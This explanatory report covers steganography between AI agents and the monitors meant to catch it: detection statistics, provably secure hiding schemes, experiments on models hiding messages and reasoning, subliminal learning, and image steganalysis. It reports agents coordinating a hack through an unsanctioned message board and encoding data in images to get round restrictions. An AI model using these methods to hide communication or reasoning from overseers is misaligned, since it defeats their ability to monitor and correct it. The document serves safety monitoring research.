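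But pooling can dilute the evidence. If only one of the 100 agents is signalling, the combined count has an expected excess of 30 against noise of 400, and the monitor's accuracy falls from 65% to about 51.5%. It therefore makes sense to keep running scores for the whole group, for each agent, and perhaps for each pair that communicates often. Choosing how to combine these scores is difficult, and Ker said in 2010 that nobody knew any good pooling strategies. Dworetzky and Fridrich report a later result in which the contest between sender and monitor has a unique equilibrium, but it assumes that both sides share a detector. In practice, each side has to guess what the other is doing.

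The law also restricts long payloads much more than short ones. At the 65% level, the sender in the example would need about 64 trillion messages to send a one-megabyte file, but only about 16,000 to send a 128-bit encryption key. A busy group of agents might exchange that many in a day.

Pooling messages is almost useless for detecting a single hidden bit. If one of 10,000 messages carries a payload bit, the expected count of "Thanks" rises by 0.3 while chance moves it by 40, so the monitor guesses correctly about 50.1% of the time. Adding another year of logs with no hidden bits only adds noise. Pooling is also almost useless against a nearly ordinary trigger that an attacker sends once, but it can help if the attacker sends the trigger thousands of times, because the monitor then has many instances to count.

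### A few strong signals in a large batch

A rare signal may still be detectable if it is strong, but averaging can miss it. Suppose a detector gives every message a score, and the scores of innocent messages follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among a million messages, 20 carry a payload and score around 4. They raise the total score by 80, but the total typically varies by about 1,000 by chance, so a monitor who averages the scores will not notice them.

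A monitor who looks only at extreme scores does much better. A million innocent messages produce an average of 0.3 scores above 5, while the 20 stego messages add about three. Only about one innocent batch in 300 would contain three or more such scores.

The square root formula greatly overestimates the relative entropy here. The Fisher information of such a strong signal is about 8.9 million, so n b² I / 2 comes to nearly 1,800 nats. The true relative entropy can't exceed 20 nats, because replacing 20 messages in a million leaves every score at least 99.998% as likely as before. The formula is derived by assuming that u is small for every score that matters, but u isn't small for a score of 5.

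Statisticians have a separate theory for this case, the detection of sparse mixtures. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) states the problem as a choice between two hypotheses. Either all n scores come from one distribution, or a small fraction of them come from another. For bell curves, let the number of unusual items be n^(1−β) and their average score be √(2r ln n). A larger β means rarer signals, and a larger r means stronger ones. For large n, reliable detection is possible if

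β < 1/2 + r, when r is at most 1/4

β < 1 − (1 − √r)², when r is between 1/4 and 1

and impossible if β is above these limits. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits Ingster with finding this boundary first and Jin with finding it independently. For a million items, it works out roughly as follows.

| Average score of the unusual items | Number needed among a million |
|---|---|
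| 0.5 | 900 |
| 1.7 | 240 |
| 2.6 | 34 |
| 3.7 | 3 |
| 5.3 | 1 |

These figures are orders of magnitude, because the theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit. For weak signals, the number needed approaches 1,000, the square root of a million, so the two theories agree in that case. As the signals get stronger, the number falls to a single item.

The monitor doesn't need to know in advance how rare or how strong the signals are. Donoho and Jin proposed a test called higher criticism in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. At each of many thresholds, the test compares the number of items above the threshold with the number expected from innocent traffic. It then keeps the largest gap, measured in standard deviations. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* confirms that this detects signals up to the boundary. Cai and Wu (2012) extend the result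 to many distributions other than bell curves in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*.

A monitor looking for one colluding pair among thousands of agents faces this kind of problem, as does one looking for a few poisoned documents in a training set. Both need a detector that gives the rare items very high scores, because more data can't make up for a weak detector. They also need to know how often innocent items score that high. Even if innocent scores follow the bell curve, a monitor would have to collect about 35 million innocent messages to see ten scores above 5. If ordinary traffic produces more high scores than the curve predicts, the three extreme scores in the example may have come from innocent messages.

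## When is detecting a hidden message provably hopeless?

Hopper and colleagues define computational security as security against monitors with limited computing time, because no real monitor can try every possible key.

### The monitor's game

The definition takes the form of a game. The monitor knows the hiding method and can draw innocent messages after any history. It chooses a payload and a history and gives them to a machine. The machine either hides the payload using a random key that the monitor can't see, or ignores the payload and returns as many innocent messages as hiding it would have taken. The monitor can repeat this with the same machine as often as its computing time allows, and then guesses whether the machine is hiding payloads or ignoring them.

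The monitor's *advantage* is the difference between how often it answers "stego" for stego objects and for covers. A monitor that flags 52% of stego objects and 50% of covers has an advantage of 0.02, and is right 51% of the time if half the objects are stego. With unlimited computing power, the largest possible advantage is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The new definition therefore keeps the old measure of success but considers only tests that somebody could run.

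A hiding method is secure if every monitor that runs in polynomial time has a negligible advantage. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length k. Negligible means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or 1 over any other fixed power of k as k grows.

The guarantee is very strong because it holds even when the monitor chooses the payload. For example, a company that suspects an AI agent of leaking a particular customer list could not tell whether the agent's messages contain it, even if the company had the list.

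### Three ingredients

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because recovering the primes from their product seems hard. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, which is a major open problem in computer science.

A *pseudorandom function* takes a key and an input. Anyone with the key can recompute its outputs, but to anyone else they look like separate coin tosses for each input. Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do.

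*Min-entropy* measures how predictable a choice is in the worst case. It is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the most likely outcome. For the earlier example of four greetings (40%, 30%, 20% and 10%), it is 1.32 bits, compared with an ordinary entropy of 1.85 bits. When a language model gives one token a probability of 0.99, the min-entropy is only about 0.014 bits, so the choice of token can hide almost no information.

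### Choosing among innocent messages

The simplest method that Hopper and colleagues prove secure hides one bit at a time by *rejection sampling*. The sender and receiver share a key and a counter that goes up with every message. The sender draws an innocent message and uses the pseudorandom function to turn the message and the counter into a bit. If that bit equals the payload bit, the sender transmits the message. If not, the sender draws a second innocent message and transmits it regardless of its bit.

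To see why this leaves the traffic unchanged, suppose first that the bits come from real coin tosses, and that the most common greeting makes up 40% of innocent traffic. Half the time, the first draw has the right bit and the sender sends it. These draws are the most common greeting 40% of the time, which contributes 20% of all messages. The other half of the time, the sender sends a second draw, which contributes another 20%, for the same total of 40%. For a message with any probability p, the sum is ½p + ½p = p.

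The real method uses a pseudorandom function instead of coin tosses. If a monitor could tell the resulting stego objects from covers, anyone could run the sender's procedure with bits from an unknown source and test the output with that monitor. Coin tosses would produce output indistinguishable from covers, while the pseudorandom function would produce stego objects, which the monitor would flag more often. The monitor would therefore distinguish the function from coin tosses, which by assumption nobody can do in feasible time.

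The receiver computes the bit of each message. This gives the intended bit with probability ½ + ¼ × (the probability that two draws differ), because if the first draw has the wrong bit, an identical second draw has it too. The probability of a correct bit is 67.5% for the four greetings and close to 75% for long messages, which hardly ever repeat. The sender therefore repeats each bit over several messages, and the receiver takes a majority vote. If each message gives the right bit 75% of the time, a vote over 25 messages is wrong about 0.3% of the time.

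Each step needs its own assumption:

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Drawing a second message | The sender can make independent draws of innocent messages after the same history |
| Keeping the distribution unchanged | Every message gets a fresh bit, so the counter never repeats |
| Replacing coin tosses with a keyed function | One-way functions exist, even for somebody who can sample the channel, and the monitor lacks the key and has limited computing time |
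| Reading the payload | Innocent messages have enough min-entropy, and the receiver has the key and the right counter |

Without the counter, the hidden message can become detectable. Suppose the key happens to map the most common greeting to 1 and the other three to 0. If a monitor chooses a payload of only 1s, that greeting will appear 64% of the time instead of 40%.

Hopper and colleagues call the supply of innocent messages the weakest point of all their constructions. Their proofs hold only if those messages are sampled perfectly, but a person who has just written one letter may be unable to write a second as if the first had never existed, and a monitor could exploit the difference.

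### What secure hiding requires

Hopper and colleagues also argue the converse, that secure steganography requires certain conditions, including the ability to imitate innocent traffic. Any secure hiding program can already do this, because when it runs with a random key and a random payload, its first message must be indistinguishable from an innocent one. So if nobody can write a program that imitates a channel, no self-contained program can hide messages securely in it. A sender may still manage it by using an outside supply of innocent messages, such as photos from a camera.

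The second condition is the existence of one-way functions. Take a 128-bit key and a random payload of 16,384 bits. If the monitor receives the payload with an unrelated cover, the cover leaves all 16,384 bits of the payload uncertain. If it receives the payload with the stego object that carries it, the uncertainty is at most about 128 bits, because the key and the object determine the payload. No feasible monitor can tell the two cases apart, even though the second contains far less randomness. By a known theorem, any process that fakes randomness in this way can be turned into a pseudorandom generator, which requires one-way functions. The argument doesn't apply to the one-time pad, whose key is as long as its payload.

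Hopper and colleagues concluded that, given access to samples from the channel, secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions exist. *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2016) disproved the "only if" part by constructing a method that works on any channel with enough min-entropy and is secure without any unproven assumption. The method needs a sender with vastly more computing time than the monitor, which Hopper and colleagues allowed because they limited only the monitor to polynomial time. With that extra time, the sender can build a function that provably looks random to the monitor.

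Berndt (2017), in *New Results on Feasibilities and Limitations of Provable Secure Steganography*, identifies this as one of three gaps in the original proof. Another is that the proof treats a process as a fixed function, although it sometimes returns random samples from the channel. The third is that a cipher built from a method of hiding messages in photographs would need a constant supply of fresh photographs, which an ordinary cipher doesn't have access to.

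Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016), in *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography*, show that when the sender is also limited to polynomial time, whether the equivalence holds depends on the channel. In one of their examples, every innocent message carries a valid digital signature, and the sender can collect signed messages but doesn't have the signing key. There are far more possible payloads than messages the sender has time to collect, so to hide many bits in each message, the sender must produce some that it never collected. Because the monitor can check signatures, the sender would have to forge them. With a suitable signature scheme, success would imply that one-way functions do not exist.

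In the other example, innocent messages are strings of random bits. An efficient method of hiding many bits in them is also an encryption scheme, so its existence does imply that one-way functions exist.

These results leave intact Hopper and colleagues' theorem that secure hiding is possible at a low rate, even among signed messages, if one-way functions exist and the sender can sample the channel. But the claim that anyone who can hide messages securely must be using a one-way function fails when the sender has far more computing time than the monitor, or when the channel supplies something that no efficient program could make. Text from a language model is not such a channel, because software generates it efficiently. If the sender also has ordinary computing time, the claim is much more plausible.

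A monitor has little hope of breaking the assumption that one-way functions exist. Without one-way functions, ordinary encryption and digital signatures would fail too, but two parties who share a long enough one-time pad could still hide messages perfectly.

### The price of having only samples

A sender can use rejection sampling to put w bits into one message by drawing messages until one matches all w bits. Each draw matches with probability 1/2^w, so the sender needs about 2^w draws. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) proves that no method can do much better if it has to work on every channel using only the channel's min-entropy and samples drawn from it. As security and reliability approach perfection, the minimum is about 2^w/(2e) draws, or 18% of 2^w. The paper also constructs methods that need about 2^w draws.

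| Bits hidden in each message | Fewest draws possible | Draws their methods need |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 190 | about 1,000 |
| 20 | about 190,000 | about 1 million |
| 40 | about 200 billion | about 1.1 trillion |

The proof has two parts. A sender who transmits only messages drawn from innocent traffic needs many draws, because a few can't cover all the possible payloads. A sender who invents messages risks sending one that would never occur in innocent traffic. If only half of all possible strings occur in that traffic and the sender can't tell which half, a monitor who can tell will catch an invented message at least half the time.

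Dedić and colleagues showed that every such method performs badly on some channel, though another method might do well on that channel. Berndt and Liśkiewicz described a single channel, made up of signed messages, on which every efficient high-rate method fails, assuming one-way functions exist.

The bound limits how much each message can carry, but it doesn't prevent hiding. A sender who photographs city scenes would need to take about a million pictures to hide 20 bits in one of them, but only about 40 to hide one bit in each of 20. The bound is therefore little obstacle to a sender who is willing to spread a message over many pictures, or who has only a bit to send.

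### Why generative models remove the limit

A sender who runs a language model knows the probability of every possible next token, so it doesn't have to draw and discard. It can divide the possible messages among the payloads in advance. With the four greetings and one random payload bit, the division could look like this:

| Payload bit | First greeting | Second greeting | Third greeting | Fourth greeting | Total |
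|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Innocent traffic | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 100% |

The sender encodes a 0 by using the first greeting 80% of the time and the fourth 20%, and a 1 by using the second 60% of the time and the third 40%. If the payload is encrypted, so that 0 and 1 are equally likely, the greetings appear exactly as often as in innocent traffic. The receiver also reads every bit correctly from a single message, compared with 67.5% of bits under rejection sampling. But the sender has to know that the first and fourth greetings together make up exactly half of innocent traffic, which samples alone could only estimate.

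A table like this is a *coupling*, a joint distribution of payloads and messages whose row totals give the distribution of payloads and whose column totals give the distribution of innocent messages. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) proved that a hiding procedure is perfectly secure if and only if a coupling produces it. If the sender ignored the payload and picked greetings in the usual proportions, that would also be a coupling and perfectly secure, but the greetings would convey nothing about the payload.

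The two couplings differ in their joint entropy. It is 1.85 bits in the table, because the greeting determines the payload bit, and 2.85 bits when the greeting and the bit are unrelated. The information transmitted is the entropy of the payload plus the entropy of the message, minus the joint entropy, which is 1 + 1.85 − 1.85 = 1 bit in the first case and 1 + 1.85 − 2.85 = 0 bits in the second. The most efficient perfectly secure procedures are therefore those with the smallest joint entropy. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates this result, which is the second theorem of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues.

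Later work has mostly tried to make such methods faster and less wasteful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes a series of them from 2021 to 2026. The most recent of these is *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, by Yan and Murawaki. Their method uses almost 100% of the entropy in the model's choices and hides up to 1,555 bits per second in text from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. At that speed, hiding a one-megabyte file takes about an hour and a half.

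Their proof of zero relative entropy assumes that the random numbers in the method are truly random. In practice, the sender and receiver generate them from a shared key, so the security is computational. Small departures from the model's probabilities can also make the message detectable. Yan and Murawaki report that two methods from 2021, which they count among the provably secure approaches, do not preserve these probabilities exactly. For example, when the token "coli" is almost certain to come next, a method that picks other tokens even slightly too often leaves a pattern that a detector can learn.

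The guarantee also applies only when the stego text is compared with innocent text from the same model. Yan and Murawaki split the total variation distance between the stego text and the real channel into the distance from the real channel to the model's ordinary output and the distance from that output to the model's stego output. Their method reduces the second distance to zero but doesn't change the first. If innocent messages come from people, a monitor may notice that a machine wrote the text, although this doesn't show that the text contains a hidden message.

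Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* that most of these methods also need the sender and receiver to run the same model on identical input. They designed a scheme in which the receiver needs only the key and the text, so a monitor can't assume that a recipient needs the model to read a payload. This doesn't establish whether AI models can carry out such procedures themselves.

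### Hiding without a shared secret

Two agents that have never shared a secret key may still be able to hide messages from a monitor. In public-key encryption, the receiver publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages and keeps a matching private key to decrypt them. *Public Key Steganography*, by von Ahn and Hopper, combines this with rejection sampling. The sender encrypts the payload with the receiver's public key, then picks innocent messages whose bits encode the ciphertext.

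Here the rule that turns messages into bits is public too. The monitor can extract the same bits as the receiver, but the bits from innocent messages also look random. The encrypted payload must therefore be indistinguishable from random bits, which public-key encryption normally doesn't ensure. An RSA ciphertext, for example, is a number smaller than a published modulus. A random string of the same length sometimes exceeds the modulus, so a monitor who never sees this happen gains evidence that the messages hide something. Von Ahn and Hopper adapt standard encryption schemes to remove such biases.

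This kind of hiding is impossible against a monitor with unlimited computing power, because the monitor could work out the private key from the public one and read everything the receiver can. Its security depends on the assumptions behind public-key encryption, such as that RSA is hard to reverse.

Publishing a key could arouse suspicion. This doesn't matter in von Ahn and Hopper's example of a government employee who leaks a story to a newspaper reporter, because the reporter can print a public key every day and only the employee needs to stay hidden. If both sides need to avoid attention, they can hide the two halves of a key exchange in ordinary messages and compute a shared key from them, but they still need some way to signal that an exchange is under way.

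A monitor can also pose as the sender, write to the suspected receiver, and watch for a reaction. Von Ahn and Hopper give a method that resists this, under an idealised assumption about hash functions. It works only on channels that a program can sample efficiently, and the sender must also publish a key. Berndt proves that no single public-key method withstands the strongest form of this probing on every channel where messages depend on earlier ones.

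### What "hopeless" does not cover

These theorems limit a monitor who has only the messages and lacks the key. They leave at least four other ways to detect or defeat a hidden channel:

- The monitor may obtain the key. It can then run the receiver's own procedure. With one-bit rejection sampling, about three quarters of the messages in a long run that repeats one payload bit will agree on that bit, compared with about half in innocent traffic.
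- The monitor may control the randomness. If it supplies the random numbers that select each token and can rerun the model exactly, only one output is correct, and any tampering with the selection shows up as a mismatch. This doesn't catch a model that encodes a message in its own probabilities, because the rerun reproduces the message.
- The monitor may alter the messages. Hopper and colleagues note that replacing every message with a fresh, independent innocent one destroys whatever it carried, even if the monitor never learns whether it carried anything.
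- The payload may have visible consequences. The proofs cover the messages but not what the receiver does after reading them.

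## Do today's AI models meet the conditions for hiding messages securely?

The proofs of secure hiding assume a sender who can imitate innocent messages, controls the random choices behind each one, and shares a secret with a receiver who decodes reliably. A program written to hide messages can meet all of these conditions, but a language model writing text without tools meets only some of them.

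### Imitating innocent output

The cover is the model's own ordinary output, which it seems well placed to imitate, but the imitation may be slightly off when it is hiding a message. The model's probabilities depend on everything in its context, which then includes the payload or an instruction to hide it. To match innocent traffic, the model would have to estimate what it would have written without them.

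Rejection sampling would avoid the problem, but a model writing straight through can't discard a token and draw another, because each token becomes part of the text as soon as the software draws it. The model could write several drafts in its written reasoning and send only one, but anyone who reads the reasoning would see the drafts.

### Control over the random choices

A model only supplies the probabilities of possible next tokens, and separate software, the sampler, draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose "steady" stands for 0 and "calm" for 1. If the model leaves their probabilities at 0.30 and 0.28, it can't control which of them the sampler draws. To send a particular bit, the model has to change the probabilities, so any code must be in the probabilities themselves.

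In principle, such a code can still be perfectly secure. To encode a 0 in the earlier four-greeting example, a model could give the first greeting a probability of 80% and the fourth 20%, and leave the draw to the sampler. However, it would have to set these probabilities accurately without any readout of them, because only the drawn token is fed back to it. If it gave the first greeting 85% instead of 80%, a monitor who counted greetings would have odds of 100 to 1 after about 1,000 messages. A monitor who also logged the model's probabilities might need far fewer messages, because the first greeting normally has a probability of 40%.

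These limits apply to a model that writes without tools. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found that agents with tools can already build such channels, and that the main remaining barrier is agreeing on a scheme and a key.

### Where a shared secret could come from

Someone could put the same key into two agents' instructions, but whoever runs the agents can read those instructions. Two copies of one model might also derive a common key from the weights they share, but a company that runs the model has those weights too. It can load another copy, show it a suspicious text and ask for the hidden message. Kerckhoffs's principle requires security to rest on a key the monitor doesn't have, so neither key would make the messages secure.

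A monitor who has a model's weights may still fail to uncover hidden messages. A copy of the model may refuse to decode them on request, or may decode them only in circumstances that the monitor hasn't thought to recreate. Searching the weights directly may be infeasible, as it is for some backdoors. A customer who rents a model can't search its weights at all, but can usually query the same model.

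In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) points out that agents don't strictly need a shared key if the channel has enough entropy. They could use public-key methods instead, but the receiver would have to keep a private key where the monitor can't see it. An agent whose prompts, notes and tool calls are all logged has no obvious place to hide one. It can't store the key in its weights either, because these normally stay fixed while it works.

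### Reading the message reliably

In theory, the receiver can be unreliable, because the sender can repeat each bit, as in the earlier example with 25 repetitions. But when imitation is imperfect, the square root law limits how many elements the sender can safely alter, so using 25 of them for each bit divides the safe payload by 25.

Current models differ widely in how well they read hidden messages. Tailor and colleagues gave three models the same 158 texts, in which odd and even word lengths spelled out a message. Gemini-3.5-Flash, which had written 153 of the texts, recovered 157 messages, while GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered one. All three read messages well when they were written openly in standard computer codes, so the hard part was probably extracting the symbols from ordinary prose. In another test, GPT-5.4-mini reconstructed all 72 messages when the researchers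 gave it the correct symbols, but only 29 when it had to extract the symbols itself.

Models can be unreliable senders too. Tailor and colleagues asked three models for answers in which the first letters of alternate sentences spelled a message. Gemini placed every letter correctly in 338 of 400 texts and Claude in 262. GPT succeeded in 17, mostly because its answers had too few sentences. The tests used each company's lighter models, so these figures probably understate what the strongest models can do.

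### Embedding a signal and reasoning in secret

Hiding reasoning requires more of a model than hiding a known message, which it only has to embed. The model has to work out each reasoning step while embedding it, and then use the hidden steps to reach an answer.

In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could pass hidden messages and hide their reasoning. They prompted models that do not reason privately before they answer. In a message-passing test, they counted a transmission as failed whenever the receiving model couldn't reconstruct the message, so the receiver may have caused some failures. To test hidden reasoning, they asked models to find their way through a simple maze while hiding the steps in other text. Karpov (2026) reports in *NEST* that the study found evidence that models could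 pass hidden messages, but little sign of hidden reasoning.

Karpov's own study separates the two abilities more carefully. To test embedding alone, Karpov gave each of 34 models a sequence of numbers and an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. The model had to answer in sentences whose first letters stood for the digits. Claude Opus 4.5 performed best. With four digits to hide, it got 92% of the numbers right and the whole sequence right in 54% of trials. With eight digits, the figures were 79% and 54%. With 16, it got 29% of the numbers right and never the whole sequence. Multi-digit numbers caused much of the difficulty, since it was right every time when the eight digits were separate single-digit numbers.

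The monitor in this test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed nearly all of these texts. But it saw only the question and the answer, while the theory assumes the monitor also knows the method and lacks only the key. Karpov's code used ten starting letters, which begin roughly 55 to 60% of English words. If innocent sentences start with them equally often, eight in a row will do so only 1 or 2% of the time. An eight-sentence answer that fit this pattern would therefore be about 60 to 120 times as likely if it carried a message than if it were innocent. A monitor could work this out knowing only the ten letters, and not which digit each stood for, so the code is far from secure in Cachin's sense.

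To test hidden reasoning, Karpov gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, problems involving arithmetic, chains of additions, equations and mazes. Karpov chose problems that each model could solve by reasoning openly but not by answering immediately. The model had to solve the problem while appearing to answer an unrelated question, hiding its reasoning in the first letters of sentences.

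Writing more tokens gives a model more steps of computation, whatever the tokens are, so each model also tried the same problems after writing 400 full stops. A success required a correct hidden answer that the monitor didn't flag, on a problem that the model failed both when it answered at once and when it wrote full stops first. The success rate was at most 11% for any model on any type of problem, and usually zero. On 236 problems, either the hidden text or the full stops led to a correct answer but not both, and in 211 of these it was the full stops. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 128 of the 236, all solved with full stops. The split was nearly even for GPT-5.4-mini, with 14 solved using full stops and 11 using hidden text.

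Karpov concludes that models can embed a signal they are given, but can't reason and embed at the same time. This is good news for monitoring written reasoning, but much less so for detecting covert signalling, because two colluding agents may already know what they want to say. A trigger is also a known payload, and a person or a program may send it.

The study also has limits that Karpov acknowledges. It relied on prompting, so it can't show what a model might learn in training, and its reasoning test covered only one kind of hiding. The models were tested with their private reasoning switched off, which excluded the Gemini models because theirs can't be switched off.

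Newer models may do better. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw colour values of a picture as a text file, without its dimensions, and let it use tools only to read the file. Astra correctly guessed that the picture was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. It was also right when they changed the width to an unusual 94 pixels. The demonstration used one card and involved no hiding, but it suggests that Astra can do substantial decoding that never appears in its written reasoning.

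### Messages without an agreed code

*How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues, October 2026) tested hidden messaging between a sender and receiver who had agreed on nothing. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to hide each of 50 short messages in a picture, using any method. The model draws by writing code that specifies every shape. The researchers then showed Fable a screenshot in a new session, without the code or the method, and asked whether the picture contained a message.

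One picture shows a lake under a night sky with 40 stars. Read from left to right, each star's height gives a letter or a space, and together they spell "The monster acts on the moonshine module". The message holds about 190 bits if the 26 letters and the space are equally likely, compared with about 27 bits for eight digits in Karpov's test.

Dellinger (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* that Fable read 39 of the 50 messages in its own pictures. GPT-6 Astra, which comes from a different company and shares no weights with Fable, read 44. With only 50 pictures, the gap could be chance, but the results show no sign that a copy of the sender had an advantage.

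Without a shared key, the sender and receiver depend on the same code being obvious to both. Fable used the heights of objects to represent letters in 33 of the 50 pictures, and in 23 of those the objects were buildings in a night skyline. This predictability helps the receiver guess the code, but it helps a monitor with a similar model just as much. If the receiver has no information that the monitor lacks, the monitor can decode the message in the same way.

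The monitor still has to ask the model to look for a hidden message. The researchers told both models to do this and let them use a programming tool. Dellinger notes that someone who tried the star picture afterwards needed quite leading prompts before either model noticed anything. An organisation that wants to catch such messages would therefore have to ask the model about every picture, and measure how often it reports messages in pictures that contain none.

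The pictures were probably far from secure against a statistical test too. In the star picture, every star's height is a multiple of five units. If each star in an ordinary picture had a one-in-five chance of this, all 40 would have such heights in about one picture in 10²⁸. Models that draw with code may use round numbers more often than chance, which would weaken this evidence, but a monitor could measure how often the same model does so in ordinary pictures.

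### A shared starting point as a key

Models can also pass on traits without any code, as in Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated it with other animals in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer containing anything else, trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest, and asked the student for its favourite animal.

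The instruction to love cats slightly changes the teacher's internal activations, which changes the numbers it writes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to those activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce the shift in the numbers by making the same internal change, which also gives it the love of cats. In a model with different starting weights, another change may reproduce the numbers equally well. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the need for shared starting weights in the same way.

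The starting weights therefore act somewhat like a key. Anyone can see the numbers, but they pass on the trait only to a related model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that no preference passed in either direction between two model families, OLMo and Qwen. For example, after Qwen trained on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for tigers, it named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4%.

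Tang, Anand and Paulo found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) that the key is not strictly necessary. They ran the experiment thousands of times on small models, mostly from the Pythia family, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
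|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some preference passed even between models from different families, but transfer was far stronger and more reliable when the models shared a starting point. This advantage largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its written numbers. A preference then passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. This training method is common, but it gives the student much more information than text would.

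Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the model's weights, not when they trained all of the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights, but they used a different model and a simpler training method. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves 50% of the time when given the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) from its training, but only 13% of the time without a system prompt. The message can also be distorted in transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up a related trait, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own.

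Subliminal learning is therefore a slow and imprecise hidden channel. It works only on a model in training, so two agents in conversation can't use it. It is a greater concern for a developer who trains models on other models' output, because filtering the data for suspicious content won't remove the trait. But the developer usually has the student's starting weights, and so has the key. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify acquired traits by comparing the trained student with its starting model, without access to the training data.

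Counting how often each number appears may also help. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept each number's frequency but not the order. These still passed on 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. A developer who had numbers from the same teacher before it acquired the trait could look for that part of the signal by comparing the frequencies. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so counting may reveal much less in those models.

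### Is the risk near or remote?

Schroeder de Witt argues that capable agents already pose the problem, because a hidden channel can do harm even if it carries little information. The argument starts from a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973, in which a program processes a customer's confidential data, sends its owner a bill, and could hide some of the data in the exact amount. Lampson's advice was to reduce the capacity of any channel that the customer can't close. That works well against an ordinary program, which has no basis for choosing one piece of data over another. An intelligent agent could pick the most damaging fact, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and send it in one bit. Limiting capacity therefore guarantees little about harm unless the limit is below the amount of information in that fact.

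Recent events give this view some support. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dellinger reports that the agents encoded information in images to get round restrictions.

Karpov's results support the view that the risk is still remote, at least for hidden reasoning. Karpov considers monitoring for prompted hidden reasoning unnecessary for now, but recommends regular tests because newer Claude models embed signals better than older ones. Nief and colleagues likewise call subliminal learning "an unstable channel for behavioral transmission". In both Karpov's tests and the image experiment, researchers told the models to hide something, so the results measure ability and provide little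 evidence of how often models would do it unasked.

Karpov and Schroeder de Witt mostly address different cases. Karpov tested models that had no tools and had to reason in hidden text, while Schroeder de Witt considers agents that have tools and may need to send only one bit. The evidence favours Schroeder de Witt for such agents, provided that they can agree on a code and keep a key secret from the monitor. Nobody has yet shown that a model writing unaided can meet all the conditions of the security proofs.

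Schroeder de Witt also expects colluding agents to gain more than monitors as models improve. This is plausible when the agents have a secret key, because a more capable monitor still doesn't have it. The image experiment suggests otherwise for agents without a key, since Astra read Fable's messages at least as well as Fable did.

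## How well do practical detectors of hidden messages work?

Many real hiding methods do not meet the conditions for secure hiding and leave statistical traces. Steganalysts first learned to find such traces in digital images, where the cover is a grid of numbers.

### A histogram test for images

A greyscale picture stores the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The simplest way to hide a message in the picture is to replace the last binary digit of each number, its least significant bit, with a bit of the encrypted message. This changes each pixel's brightness by at most one step, which nobody can see.

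The change does affect the histogram, which counts the pixels at each brightness. The values 100 and 101 differ only in their last bit, so embedding can turn either one into the other but not into anything else. Encrypted bits are 0 half the time, so if every pixel carries one, the pixels that started at 100 or 101 end up split about evenly between the two values. In untouched photographs, the split is usually less even.

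Take a photograph with 1,200 pixels at 100 and 800 at 101. After embedding, each value has about 1,000 pixels, give or take 22. A monitor can check for this in four steps:

1. Count the pixels at each brightness, and group the 256 values into 128 pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on).
2. For each pair with counts a and b, calculate (a − b)² / (a + b). The untouched pair above gives 80, while a pair that carries random bits gives about 1 on average.
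3. Add up the results. A picture full of payload scores about 128, with a typical variation of 16.
4. Flag the picture if the total is low. A threshold of 170 catches about 99% of pictures in which every pixel carries payload.

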